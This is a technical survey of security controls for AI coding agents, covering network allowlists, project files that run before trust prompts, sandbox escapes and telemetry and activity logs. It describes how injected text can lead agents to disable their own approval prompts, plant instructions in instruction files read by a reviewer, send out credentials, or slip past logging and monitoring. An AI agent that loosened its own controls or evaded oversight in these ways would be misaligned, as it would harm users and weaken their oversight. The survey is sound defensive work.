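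*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) describes a git gateway that the agent uses in place of the production repository. The user supervises what passes from the gateway to the real repository. Codex cloud supplies secrets to the scripts that prepare the environment, then removes them before the agent starts. The agent could still read a secret if a setup script had written it to a file.

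Secrets can easily end up where agents will find them. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that an audit of a healthcare organisation's agents found 12 API keys in a shell startup file. The solution was to put the credentials in a separate container beside each agent's container, with a proxy that uses them on the agent's behalf.

### OpenAI's network policy for Codex

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, published on 8 May 2026, gives an example of these controls in daily use. OpenAI allows its staff's agents to reach expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The published settings are short:

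| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed domains | `login.microsoftonline.com`, `*.openai.com` | Codex connects without asking |
| Denied domains | `pastebin.com` | Codex can't connect |
| Local connections | Allowed | Commands can reach services on the developer's machine |
| Web search | Cached only | Searches use OpenAI's stored copies of pages |

Blocking one text-sharing site would do little by itself, because an attacker could use another. The other sites require approval, and no allow rule can override the deny entry for the blocked site. OpenAI also uses a model to review eligible approval requests, so a model may decide whether Codex can contact an unfamiliar domain.

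Two of the choices are fairly loose. The entry for `*.openai.com` covers all of the company's subdomains, and the published settings show no equivalent of Cowork's check, which ties a command's requests to the right account. Turning on the local-connection setting, which is off by default, also removes the guard on private network addresses.

OpenAI stores Codex's login credentials in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for passwords, and requires staff to log in through the company's ChatGPT workspace. It also logs the proxy's decisions and uses the logs to find where the policy blocks or interrupts too much. An organisation can set `managed_allowed_domains_only` to stop users from adding domains to the allowed list, though OpenAI's published example doesn't include that setting.

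### Work that needs the network

Developers need the network for much of their work, but every exception to network restrictions gives an attacker or a mistaken agent another possible way to do harm. The most common need is installing packages. Codex cloud gives setup scripts full internet access for this, then runs the agent offline by default. An agent that needs another library halfway through a task can't download it unless someone has turned on internet access.

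Vendors offer ready-made lists to avoid that problem. GitHub enables one by default for its Copilot cloud agent, covering package and container registries. The optional "common dependencies" list in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* contains 71 domains, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. The strictest test in *Permission Denied* used a list of 205 domains adapted from the one for Claude Code on the web. Lists of this size block an attacker's private server, but they include large public services where an attacker can open an account.

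Some tools allow narrower rules. Codex cloud can restrict requests to HTTP methods meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads, although a request to read a page can still carry a short secret in its URL. With GitHub's firewall, an administrator can allow a single path on a site, such as the one for a project's packages, without allowing every project there.

An agent needs less network access to look up documentation if it uses a search tool instead of a command. Codex's default search returns pages from OpenAI's stored index, and commands stay offline. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted, because a stored page can contain injected instructions.

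Private services are harder to accommodate. A database driver that ignores the proxy can't connect from Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests running the command outside it. The command can then reach any host and has the user's full access to files. On macOS, git over SSH doesn't work in the sandbox, and if a developer excludes git's network commands from it, those commands get the same access. Switching the repository to HTTPS keeps git inside the sandbox but requires setting up another credential.

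A company can also connect Codex's cloud sessions to its private network through Tailscale, a service that links machines securely. Heaton quotes Tailscale's warning that by default Codex "could reach nearly everything" on that network. Tailscale recommends giving the agent its own identity and writing rules for it, so it doesn't inherit the access of the employee who created its key.

Someone also has to maintain the list of allowed domains. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take trial and error. *Caging the Agents* reports that services change their addresses, which can make address-based rules outdated, and that developers ask for temporary exceptions. If nobody removes an exception after the task, every later session can use it.

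## Project files that change the controls or run outside them

The controls described so far come from the vendor, the user or an administrator. But a coding agent also takes settings from the project it works on, which a stranger may have written. Many files in a repository tell other programs what to run, even though downloading them looks like downloading data.

| In the project folder | What reads it | What it can do |
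|---|---|---|
| Agent settings, such as `.claude/settings.json` | The harness | Add permission rules and hooks |
| MCP server definitions, such as `.mcp.json` | The harness | Start a program on the user's machine |
| Instruction files, such as `CLAUDE.md` | The model | Change what the agent tries to do |
| Git's own configuration | git | Start helper programs |
| Editor settings, such as those in `.vscode` | The code editor | Define tasks for the editor to run |
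| Build files, such as `package.json` | npm and other build tools | Run scripts |

The problem is older than coding agents. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), 2021 versions of VS Code and JetBrains' editors also had flaws that let a project bypass the check on whether the user trusted it. Coding agents make it worse because they can rewrite these files while they work.

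### Settings that load before the user agrees

When a user first opens a folder, agents such as Claude Code prompt the user to confirm that they trust it. This prompt should appear before the harness loads the folder's configuration. If the harness acts on a file before the prompt appears, the user can't prevent that action by declining.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let Claude Code process input from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust that folder. In the simplest case, a developer downloads a repository to review a proposed change, and the repository's settings file defines a hook. Claude Code read project settings during startup, so it ran the hook before showing the trust prompt. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs anything from the project's configuration.

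A later update can undo this kind of fix. The Hacker News reports that version 2.0.34, released in November 2025, stopped Claude Code from running a particular git command before the trust prompt. The security company Manifold found that version 2.1.193, from June 2026, ran the command before the prompt, and Anthropic had fixed this again by version 2.1.196.

Manifold found eight related flaws in seven agents. Agents run git in the background, for example to find the current branch, and git follows the configuration in the project. That configuration could make git start a program outside the agent's sandbox without an approval request. In Claude Code and Hermes, this happened before the user had accepted the trust prompt. An ordinary clone doesn't copy this configuration, but an archive or a shared folder can include it. On 1 September 2026, four of the flaws still worked: one each in Hermes,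 Qwen Code and Grok Build, and a second one in Claude Code.

Cursor's command-line agent had a flaw that worked through an ordinary clone of a repository. *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the flaw in a feature that gives the agent its own copy of a project. For this feature, Cursor ran a setup command from a file in the repository before showing the trust prompt. It ran the command outside the sandbox, even if the user had explicitly turned the sandbox on.

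Manifold reported this on 20 July, and three days later Cursor changed the setup command to run only after the user accepts the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, so users of older versions may not know they need to update. When Manifold published its findings on 10 August, the command still ran outside the sandbox. Users can avoid this by using a flag to skip the setup step.

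Two advisories from October 2026 concern MCP servers. Cornelißen reports that versions of JetBrains' Junie CLI before 26.8.3 could run code through the MCP configuration of a project the user had not trusted. JetBrains gives no further details. Version 3.11.2.6792 of ZCode, an agent from the Chinese company Z.ai, connected to every MCP server listed in a repository as soon as the user opened it. For local servers, ZCode started the program named in the entry without asking. In the finder's demonstration, a misleading tool description also led the agent to send ZCode's stored credentials to an outside server. It is unclear from the advisory whether a later version fixes the flaw, and Cornelißen recommends keeping ZCode away from other people's repositories.

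Amazon Q's extension for VS Code had a similar flaw. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* found that the extension started a project's MCP servers when the user opened the folder, and that the servers inherited all of the user's environment variables. For developers who work with cloud services, those variables often include access keys.

### What a "yes" to the trust prompt covers

Claude Code applies some project settings before the user answers. Settings in a project's shared file take effect at different times, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation and its account of the earlier fixes.

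| When it takes effect | Project setting |
|---|---|
| At once | Deny rules and ask rules |
| After the user trusts the folder | Allow rules, hooks, access to additional folders, sources of plugins, most environment variables |
| Never | Starting in auto or bypass mode, turning on telemetry exports |

Rules that only add restrictions on the agent can safely apply immediately. The settings in the last row must come from outside the project, such as from the user's own configuration. Before version 2.1.257, however, a project file could start Claude Code in bypass mode.

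Claude Code makes an exception for the user's local settings file, which is in the project folder but normally stays out of the repository. It applies the file's allow rules without a trust prompt. If git tracks the file, someone else may have supplied it, so Claude Code waits for the user's trust before applying the rules.

Trust prompts have not always told users about a project's MCP servers. Adversa AI found that Claude Code used to warn about these servers and offer to continue without them, but version 2.1 replaced the warning with a general "Quick safety check" that didn't mention them. GitHub's Copilot CLI also left MCP servers out of its trust prompt. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code asks separately before using a project's MCP servers in an interactive session, but Adversa AI found that a repository could include settings that gave this approval in advance. A user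 who thought the safety check was about reading source code could therefore have agreed to start a program without realizing it.

Claude Code saves the user's decision to trust a folder, even though the folder's contents may change later. It also applies most changes to hooks and permissions without a restart. Anthropic says trust checks happen on the first run in a codebase and for new MCP servers. If a developer downloads a colleague's changes a month later and they include a new hook, the hook therefore probably takes effect without a trust check.

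In headless mode, Claude Code skips the trust check. It also loads the project's MCP servers without asking, according to Cornelißen, although users can block individual servers in their settings. This is especially risky on servers that review code from strangers. Tenable (2026) found that Anthropic's GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code on proposed changes, automatically approved all of a project's MCP servers. If someone with sufficient rights started the action on a malicious change, it launched the attacker's server with access to the workflow's secrets. Tenable reported this in February 2026, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.78 of the action.

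Instruction files reach the model whether or not anyone has checked them, though they don't run anything themselves. Even headless sessions, which have no trust prompt, load `CLAUDE.md`. Anthropic says the model receives the file as a user message. In auto mode, the model reviewer also reads it, according to Anthropic's documentation from September. An attacker's text can therefore reach the reviewer through a stranger's `CLAUDE.md`, even though Claude Code withholds tool outputs from the reviewer.

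An instruction file is more dangerous if the harness treats its contents as instructions from the user. Mindgard's *From Project Guidance to Command Execution* reports that Junie did this with a repository's instruction file, which could lead it to run unsafe commands. JetBrains fixed this in December 2025. Mindgard recommends that agents keep a project's guidance separate from the user's intentions, so that text in a repository can never count as approval.

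### When the agent can edit its own settings

An agent's settings are often in the same folder as the code it edits, so an agent with permission to change the project can also change its own controls unless the harness makes an exception. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger disclosed that injected text could lead GitHub Copilot in VS Code to edit a workspace settings file and turn off its own approval requests. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month.

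Claude Code limits the agent's changes to **protected paths** more tightly than its changes to other project files. The list in Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 includes `.claude`, `.git`, `.vscode` and `.mcp.json`, along with shell startup files and the configuration of several package managers. A write to one of these paths needs the user's approval even in `acceptEdits` mode, and goes to the model reviewer in auto mode.

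An allow rule can't approve a write to a protected path in advance, because Claude Code checks for these paths before it considers allow rules. However, the approval prompt may offer to allow all edits to the `.claude` folder for the rest of the session. A user who accepts this to let Claude fix one skill file, for example, also lets it change the project's hooks.

Bypass mode has removed the protection since version 2.1.126, released on 1 May 2026, according to Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)* (2026). A user who wants a firmer limit can turn on `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which blocks Claude Code's editing tools from changing settings files in any mode.

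The list doesn't include `CLAUDE.md`, so in auto mode Claude can rewrite its own standing instructions without a review. This is useful when a developer asks it to record a project's conventions. But an injected instruction could also be saved there, and both Claude and the reviewer would read it in later sessions.

The harness also enforces lists of protected paths, and its check can miss a write by a script that the agent starts. Codex's sandbox stops such writes by keeping `.git` and the agent's own settings folders read-only. But git writes to `.git` with every commit, so even an ordinary commit has to run outside the sandbox.

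The agent normally can't change managed settings if an administrator stores them in a system folder that ordinary users can't modify. Claude Code keeps a copy of settings from Anthropic's web console in the user's `.claude` folder, and that copy is on the protected list. An organisation can record or block changes to the other settings files by attaching a script to Claude Code's `ConfigChange` event.

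Hermes reads its bypass setting only at startup. Similarly, a Claude Code session that started without bypass mode available can't switch to it later. An agent could still change the value that Hermes reads for the next session, so the place where Hermes gets the setting also needs protection.

### Files that a trusted program runs later

Even an agent that can't change its own settings can affect what happens outside the sandbox. For example, it might edit the test script in `package.json`, which is a normal change inside the workspace. The sandbox restricts that script when the agent runs it, but if the developer then runs `npm test` in another terminal, the script has the developer's full access.

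Editors and other tools read project files automatically, so something may run without the developer knowing. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways in which agents could cross their sandbox's boundary, nearly always by writing or changing something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or relied on. Pillar Security, where the three researchers work, published the findings on 20 July with the vendors' responses.

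| Product | Findings | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 3 | Fixed, two of them in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | 1 | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | 1, shared | Fixed |
| Antigravity, Google's code editor | 2 | Accepted as valid but downgraded |

Google lowered the severity of the Antigravity findings because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user or get them to trust a repository with hidden instructions. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either flaw.

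Cursor closed Manifold's report for a similar reason, saying that the user had to clone or open an attacker's repository. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. Cursor's argument is weak here because the command ran before the user could refuse. Google's argument is stronger when the harmful file was already in the repository the user chose to trust. But if injected text leads the agent to create the file later, the user trusted the repository before the file existed. The attacker may also have supplied only a bug report or a web page, which no trust prompt covers.

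Protected paths also help here, because many of them hold files that other programs act on. Claude Code's list covers the settings of two families of code editors, scripts that run when a developer commits code, and files that specify which version of some build tools to download. Protecting these paths gives the user or the reviewer a chance to stop a suspicious change before another program reads it.

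However, the list leaves out `package.json`, which agents have to edit for everyday tasks such as adding a library. Protecting every file that can cause a program to run would bring back many of the approval requests that auto mode and sandboxes were meant to remove. Cohen and colleagues therefore also recommend restricting the programs that read the files. For example, an editor extension that looks for a Python installation could apply the agent's restrictions to whatever it finds and runs.

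### A design rule for each case

To guard against settings that load too early, a harness should let nothing in a folder start a program until the user has agreed, including programs the harness starts for its own purposes, such as git. Anthropic advises developers to be as cautious about opening a project and loading its configuration as they would be about a request from the internet. Because the fault in Claude Code came back after a fix, vendors also need to test the startup order with every release.

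An agent should not be able to loosen its own limits by editing a project. The most reliable way to prevent this is to keep those limits in files that the operating system stops the agent's processes from changing. If the settings have to stay in the project, the harness should ask the user to approve each change that gives the agent more freedom. NVIDIA says that, for sandbox controls generally, a single approval covering many later runs "is not an adequate control". The same reasoning applies to trusting a folder once when its settings keep changing.

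A file that an agent has written or changed should run with no more access than the agent had, unless a person has reviewed the change. Cohen and colleagues suggest that tools track which files came from the user, the repository or the agent, so that an editor could ask before running anything the agent created. Until editors do that, a developer can get much of the benefit by running tests and builds in the same container as the agent, and by reading changes to scripts and configuration before using them anywhere else.

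## What agents report to vendors and what records users get

Network limits apply to the commands an agent runs, but the harness also sends data itself. It has to send data to the model, which usually runs on a company's servers. It may also send usage statistics to the vendor and a log of the agent's actions to the user's employer. People often call all of this telemetry, but each flow has its own contents, recipient and way to turn it off.

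### Four flows with one name

Suppose a developer asks an agent to run the tests, and one of them fails. The request can produce four kinds of data.

| Flow | What it contains in this case | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests | The developer's words, the files the agent reads and the test output | The company that runs the model, sometimes by way of the agent's vendor |
| Usage statistics and error reports | How long the model took to answer, or a crash in the harness | The vendor |
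| Data kept for training | The conversation, stored to improve later models | The vendor |
| Activity logs | A record that a shell command ran and who approved it | The developer's own organisation |

The first flow stops only if the user runs a model locally. If the user supplies a personal API key, requests may still pass through the agent vendor's servers. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, these requests still go through Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt.

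Telemetry settings are easy to misread. In Claude Code, `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` stops usage statistics from going to Anthropic, while `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY` turns on activity logs for the user's organisation. OpenAI states that telemetry in Codex is off by default, but it is referring to activity logs, not to what statistics OpenAI receives or whether it trains on the user's code.

### Defaults by product and account type

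Grok Build needs two rows in the table below because the name now covers both Cursor's editor and an older terminal tool from xAI, which is part of SpaceX (AlternativeTo, *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build*, 2026). Bonifacic (2026) reported Cursor's change of name on 30 November in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. The terminal tool now runs on Cursor's harness, so July findings about it may not describe the current version.

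| Agent and date | Usage statistics to the vendor | Training on personal accounts' data | Training on business accounts' data | Activity logs for the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, May to September 2026 | On | If the user's privacy setting allows it | No, unless the organisation opts in | Off |
| Codex, by June 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Off |
| Gemini CLI, 2025 | On | Depends on the sign-in method | Depends on the sign-in method | Off |
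| GitHub Copilot, since 24 April 2026 | Unconfirmed | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | Unconfirmed |
| Grok Build editor, November 2026 | Unconfirmed | If Privacy Mode is off | No by default, because Privacy Mode starts on | Audit logs on Enterprise plans |
| Grok Build terminal tool, July 2026 | On | Yes, unless the user opts out | xAI keeps no code under a zero-retention agreement | Unconfirmed |

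The next table lists the settings that stop each flow.

| Agent | Setting | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` | Usage statistics |
| Claude Code | `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING=1` | Error reports |
| Claude Code | Data privacy controls on claude.ai | Training on a personal account's data |
| Codex | `exporter = "none"`, the default | Export of activity logs |
| Gemini CLI | `usageStatisticsEnabled` set to `false` | Usage statistics |
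| GitHub Copilot | "Privacy" in the account settings | Training |
| Grok Build editor | Privacy Mode | Training, and most storage by model providers |
| Grok Build terminal tool | `/privacy` | Retention of code and session records |

By default, Claude Code does not send statistics or error reports for users who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Anthropic says the statistics contain no code or file paths.

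Gemini CLI has had separate controls for usage statistics and activity logs since 2025, when Google's *Refactor usage statistics to be a top-level setting* split them. According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, from August 2026, a project's settings override the user's. A repository could therefore turn statistics back on for a user who had opted out, unless Gemini CLI exempts that setting. An administrator can prevent this with the system settings file, which overrides both.

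### Training and retention

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained its models on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. The data GitHub may use includes prompts, accepted suggestions, the code around the cursor, file names and repository structure. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model providers.

GitHub doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", but it can train on the code Copilot processes when someone uses it in a private repository, unless that user has opted out. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), opting out stops collection from that point on, so it may not affect data GitHub already has.

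Anthropic keeps conversations from a personal Claude account for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days otherwise. It keeps data from business accounts for 30 days by default, and Enterprise customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. If a business volunteers its Claude Code data for training, Anthropic stores that data for up to two years, and the choice applies to every member of the organisation.

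Users can override these periods without meaning to. The `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the whole conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. After a satisfaction survey, Claude Code may ask to upload the session's transcript. It removes known types of API keys and tokens before uploading but leaves source code unchanged.

Zero-retention agreements have exceptions. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, even though several customers had such agreements. Cursor's *Privacy and data* describes a reasonable approach, in which models whose providers require data retention stay off until an administrator approves them.

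Claude Code also keeps a plain-text copy of each session on the user's machine for 30 days by default. Commands in its sandbox can read most of the user's files, so a malicious test script could search these copies for a password that an earlier session had printed. Users can shorten the period with `cleanupPeriodDays` or use `denyRead` to stop sandboxed commands from reading the folder that holds the copies.

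### Grok Build's repository uploads

In July 2026, *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026) showed that a training setting does not necessarily limit what data leaves the user's machine. The researcher planted files with unique markers and routed traffic from version 0.2.93 of the terminal tool through a proxy that could decrypt it.

The researcher told the agent to reply "OK" and not to open any files, but the harness uploaded the whole repository as a git bundle, a single file that holds a project's tracked files and their history. cereblab cloned the intercepted bundle and found the marker from a file the agent had been told not to open. The same thing happened with a second repository.

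In another test, with 12 GB of random files, requests to the model totaled 192 KB, while uploads to xAI's storage had reached 5.1 GiB when cereblab stopped recording. Turning off "Improve the model", xAI's training setting, made no difference.

An instruction to the model couldn't have prevented the upload, because the harness sent the files regardless of what the model did. An approval rule couldn't have either, because the upload wasn't a tool call.

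The evidence shows that xAI received and stored the code, but not that xAI trained on it or that anyone read it. A git bundle also leaves out uncommitted files. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who reported a much wider upload, of a home directory with SSH keys and a password database, but cereblab's captures don't confirm that.

On 13 July the uploads stopped without a software update. The Hacker News (2026) reports that xAI's server had begun sending the same version of the tool a setting that disabled them. A vendor can therefore change what an installed agent sends without the user doing anything. On 15 July xAI published the tool's source code, and Willison found that one of the old upload functions now only returns an error.

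xAI said that it had turned off retention by default from 12 July and was deleting the data it had kept. It also said that it had always respected a user's choice to disable uploads. This is hard to square with cereblab's tests, which found no setting that stopped them, unless xAI meant a different control. cereblab later tested the new `/privacy` command and found that it governs what xAI keeps rather than what the tool sends. By 28 July, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), xAI's documentation also described a consent screen for data retention.

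Deleting an exposed credential doesn't make it safe again. The Hacker News advises users to replace any credential in a tracked file or in the repository's history, even if they have since removed it from the current files.

cereblab found no such uploads from Claude Code or Codex. Gemini CLI sent none while idle, but a usage limit cut short its realistic test. Cursor's editor does upload a whole codebase if the user chooses to index it for search. Cursor documents this, and says that it discards the readable code after each request and may keep only file names, hashes and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the code's meaning.

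### Whether a network block stops the harness

The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code don't limit the harness's own network traffic, so turning off network access for commands doesn't stop the harness from sending model requests, usage statistics or activity logs.

Even if a user sandboxes the whole agent, a list of allowed domains may not be able to block one kind of traffic while allowing another. In cereblab's test, Grok Build sent both its model requests and most of the captured repository uploads to `cli-chat-proxy.grok.com`, so allowing the domain the agent needed would also have allowed those uploads. Claude Code's error reports are easier to block because they go to a separate company, Sentry.

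Traffic checks can also miss uploads if they cover only one process. cereblab first measured a single process, saw it send less than 1 MB and wrongly concluded that the uploads had failed, when a separate process was handling them.

Google's 2025 *Gemini CLI Observability Guide* said that activity logging didn't work in sandbox mode, so users of that version had to choose between logging and sandboxing.

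### What else an opt-out turns off

Turning off Claude Code's usage statistics also turns off its satisfaction surveys. Turning off error reports also keeps internal errors out of the organisation's own activity logs, so a security team that wants those events has to let Claude Code send error reports to the vendor too.

A broader setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_NONESSENTIAL_TRAFFIC`, stops statistics, error reports and surveys. Claude Code still sends a site's hostname to Anthropic before fetching a web page, and Anthropic compares it with a list of unsafe sites. If a company's firewall blocks Anthropic's servers, the fetches fail. An administrator can set `skipWebFetchPreflight` to let Claude Code fetch pages without this check.

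Before version 2.1.302, turning off statistics could also affect the permission mode of headless runs, as noted earlier.

GitHub says people who opt out of training keep all of Copilot's features. Codex's activity logs are off by default.

If many people opt out of statistics, the public also learns less about how coding agents are used. Much of what researchers know about approval requests comes from vendors' data, including Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of them. Counting approvals takes only statistics, which need not contain any code, but Anthropic's comparison of harm in manual and auto mode required a model to judge what happened in real sessions. Outsiders can't check either result against the data.

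### How activity logs work

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI can all export logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for records of what software does. Google's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* stresses that users can send the records to any compatible service. In Claude Code, the process works like this:

1. An administrator turns on logging and gives the address of a collector, a server that receives the records.
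2. The harness creates an event whenever something notable happens, such as a prompt, an approval or a finished tool call.
3. It sends the events in batches, every five seconds by default.
4. The security team searches the events or sets alerts. An identifier links each event to the prompt that led to it.

The table compares the main events. The Claude Code column draws on Anthropic's *Monitoring*, and the Codex column draws on OpenAI's documentation and its May 2026 article on its own use of Codex.

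| | Claude Code, September 2026 | Codex, by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Its length, and its text only if the administrator enables that | Its length, and its text only if the administrator enables that |
| Approval decision | Accepted or rejected, and whether by settings, a hook or the user | Approved or denied, and whether by configuration or the user |
| Tool result | Tool, success and duration, with the command's text only if enabled | Success, duration and a snippet of the output |
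| Network decision | No separate event | Connections that the proxy allowed or denied |
| Permission settings | Each change of mode and what caused it | The sandbox mode and approval policy at the start |

By default, a Claude Code log shows that the agent used the shell but not which command it ran, so it would be of little help to an investigator trying to find out whether the agent deleted a database. Setting `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1` adds the full command and whether the agent asked to run it outside the sandbox.

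Even then, the log may not show why a command ran. Claude Code records the source as `config` whenever it decides without asking the user, whether the decision came from an allow rule or the permission mode. Users can therefore tell from the log that nobody was asked to approve a command, but not which setting to tighten.

These logs come from the harness, so they have the same gap as an approval gate. For `npm test`, they record one command and its result, but not the files the test script opened or the programs it started.

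Including prompts and commands makes a log more useful but also more harmful if it leaks. OpenAI advises leaving out prompt text unless company policy permits it, because prompts can include source code and other sensitive data. Even without prompt text, a Codex log could include a snippet of output containing a password that a failed test printed.

Developers may be able to interfere with the logs. Since version 2.1.217, Claude Code has stopped them from redirecting events away from a collector specified in managed settings. They can still turn off one type of record unless the administrator also locks the setting that selects it. Events normally include the developer's email address, but when Claude Code uses an API key or another company's cloud, the administrator has to add an identity.

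### How OpenAI investigates alerts with Codex logs

OpenAI collects Codex logs from its own staff, including the text of their prompts. Ordinary security software on a laptop can report that Codex started an unusual process or changed a file, but not what the user had asked for.

When such an alert arrives, an AI agent reads the original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any blocked connections in the Codex log. It then gives its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the activity was expected, an honest mistake or something to escalate. Enterprise and Edu customers can also get Codex activity logs through OpenAI's compliance service.

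The two sources complement each other because the security software records processes that the harness misses, and the harness records the request behind them. OpenAI gives no figures for how many real incidents this has caught or how often the AI agent misjudges one.

An investigation starts only after the command has run. The PocketOS database was deleted in nine seconds. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a log of prompts and commands would have led investigators to the pasted instructions, but only after the credentials had been sent out.

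Some attacks may be hard to spot in the logs. Anthropic warns that when a poisoned tool result causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only "a successful, authorized API call". Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results before the model reads them, although this adds delay and doesn't catch everything.

### When a virtual machine hides the agent

When Anthropic offered Claude Cowork to businesses, the businesses' security teams asked why their endpoint detection and response software, which watches computers for signs of an attack, couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork's virtual machine hides the agent's activity from this software, and administrators can only retrieve event logs afterwards.

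Those logs can help to reconstruct an incident, but the company's security software can't stop a suspicious process that it never detects. Commands in Claude Code's ordinary sandbox are easier for that software to detect because they run as processes on the host. Anthropic advises other developers to expect this objection early, particularly from companies that must prove they monitor every machine.

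Network traffic is a partial substitute because it has to leave the virtual machine. Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers and sends all outbound traffic through a proxy that keeps an audit log. Such a log can reveal an upload to an unfamiliar site, but it doesn't record files the agent deletes inside the machine.
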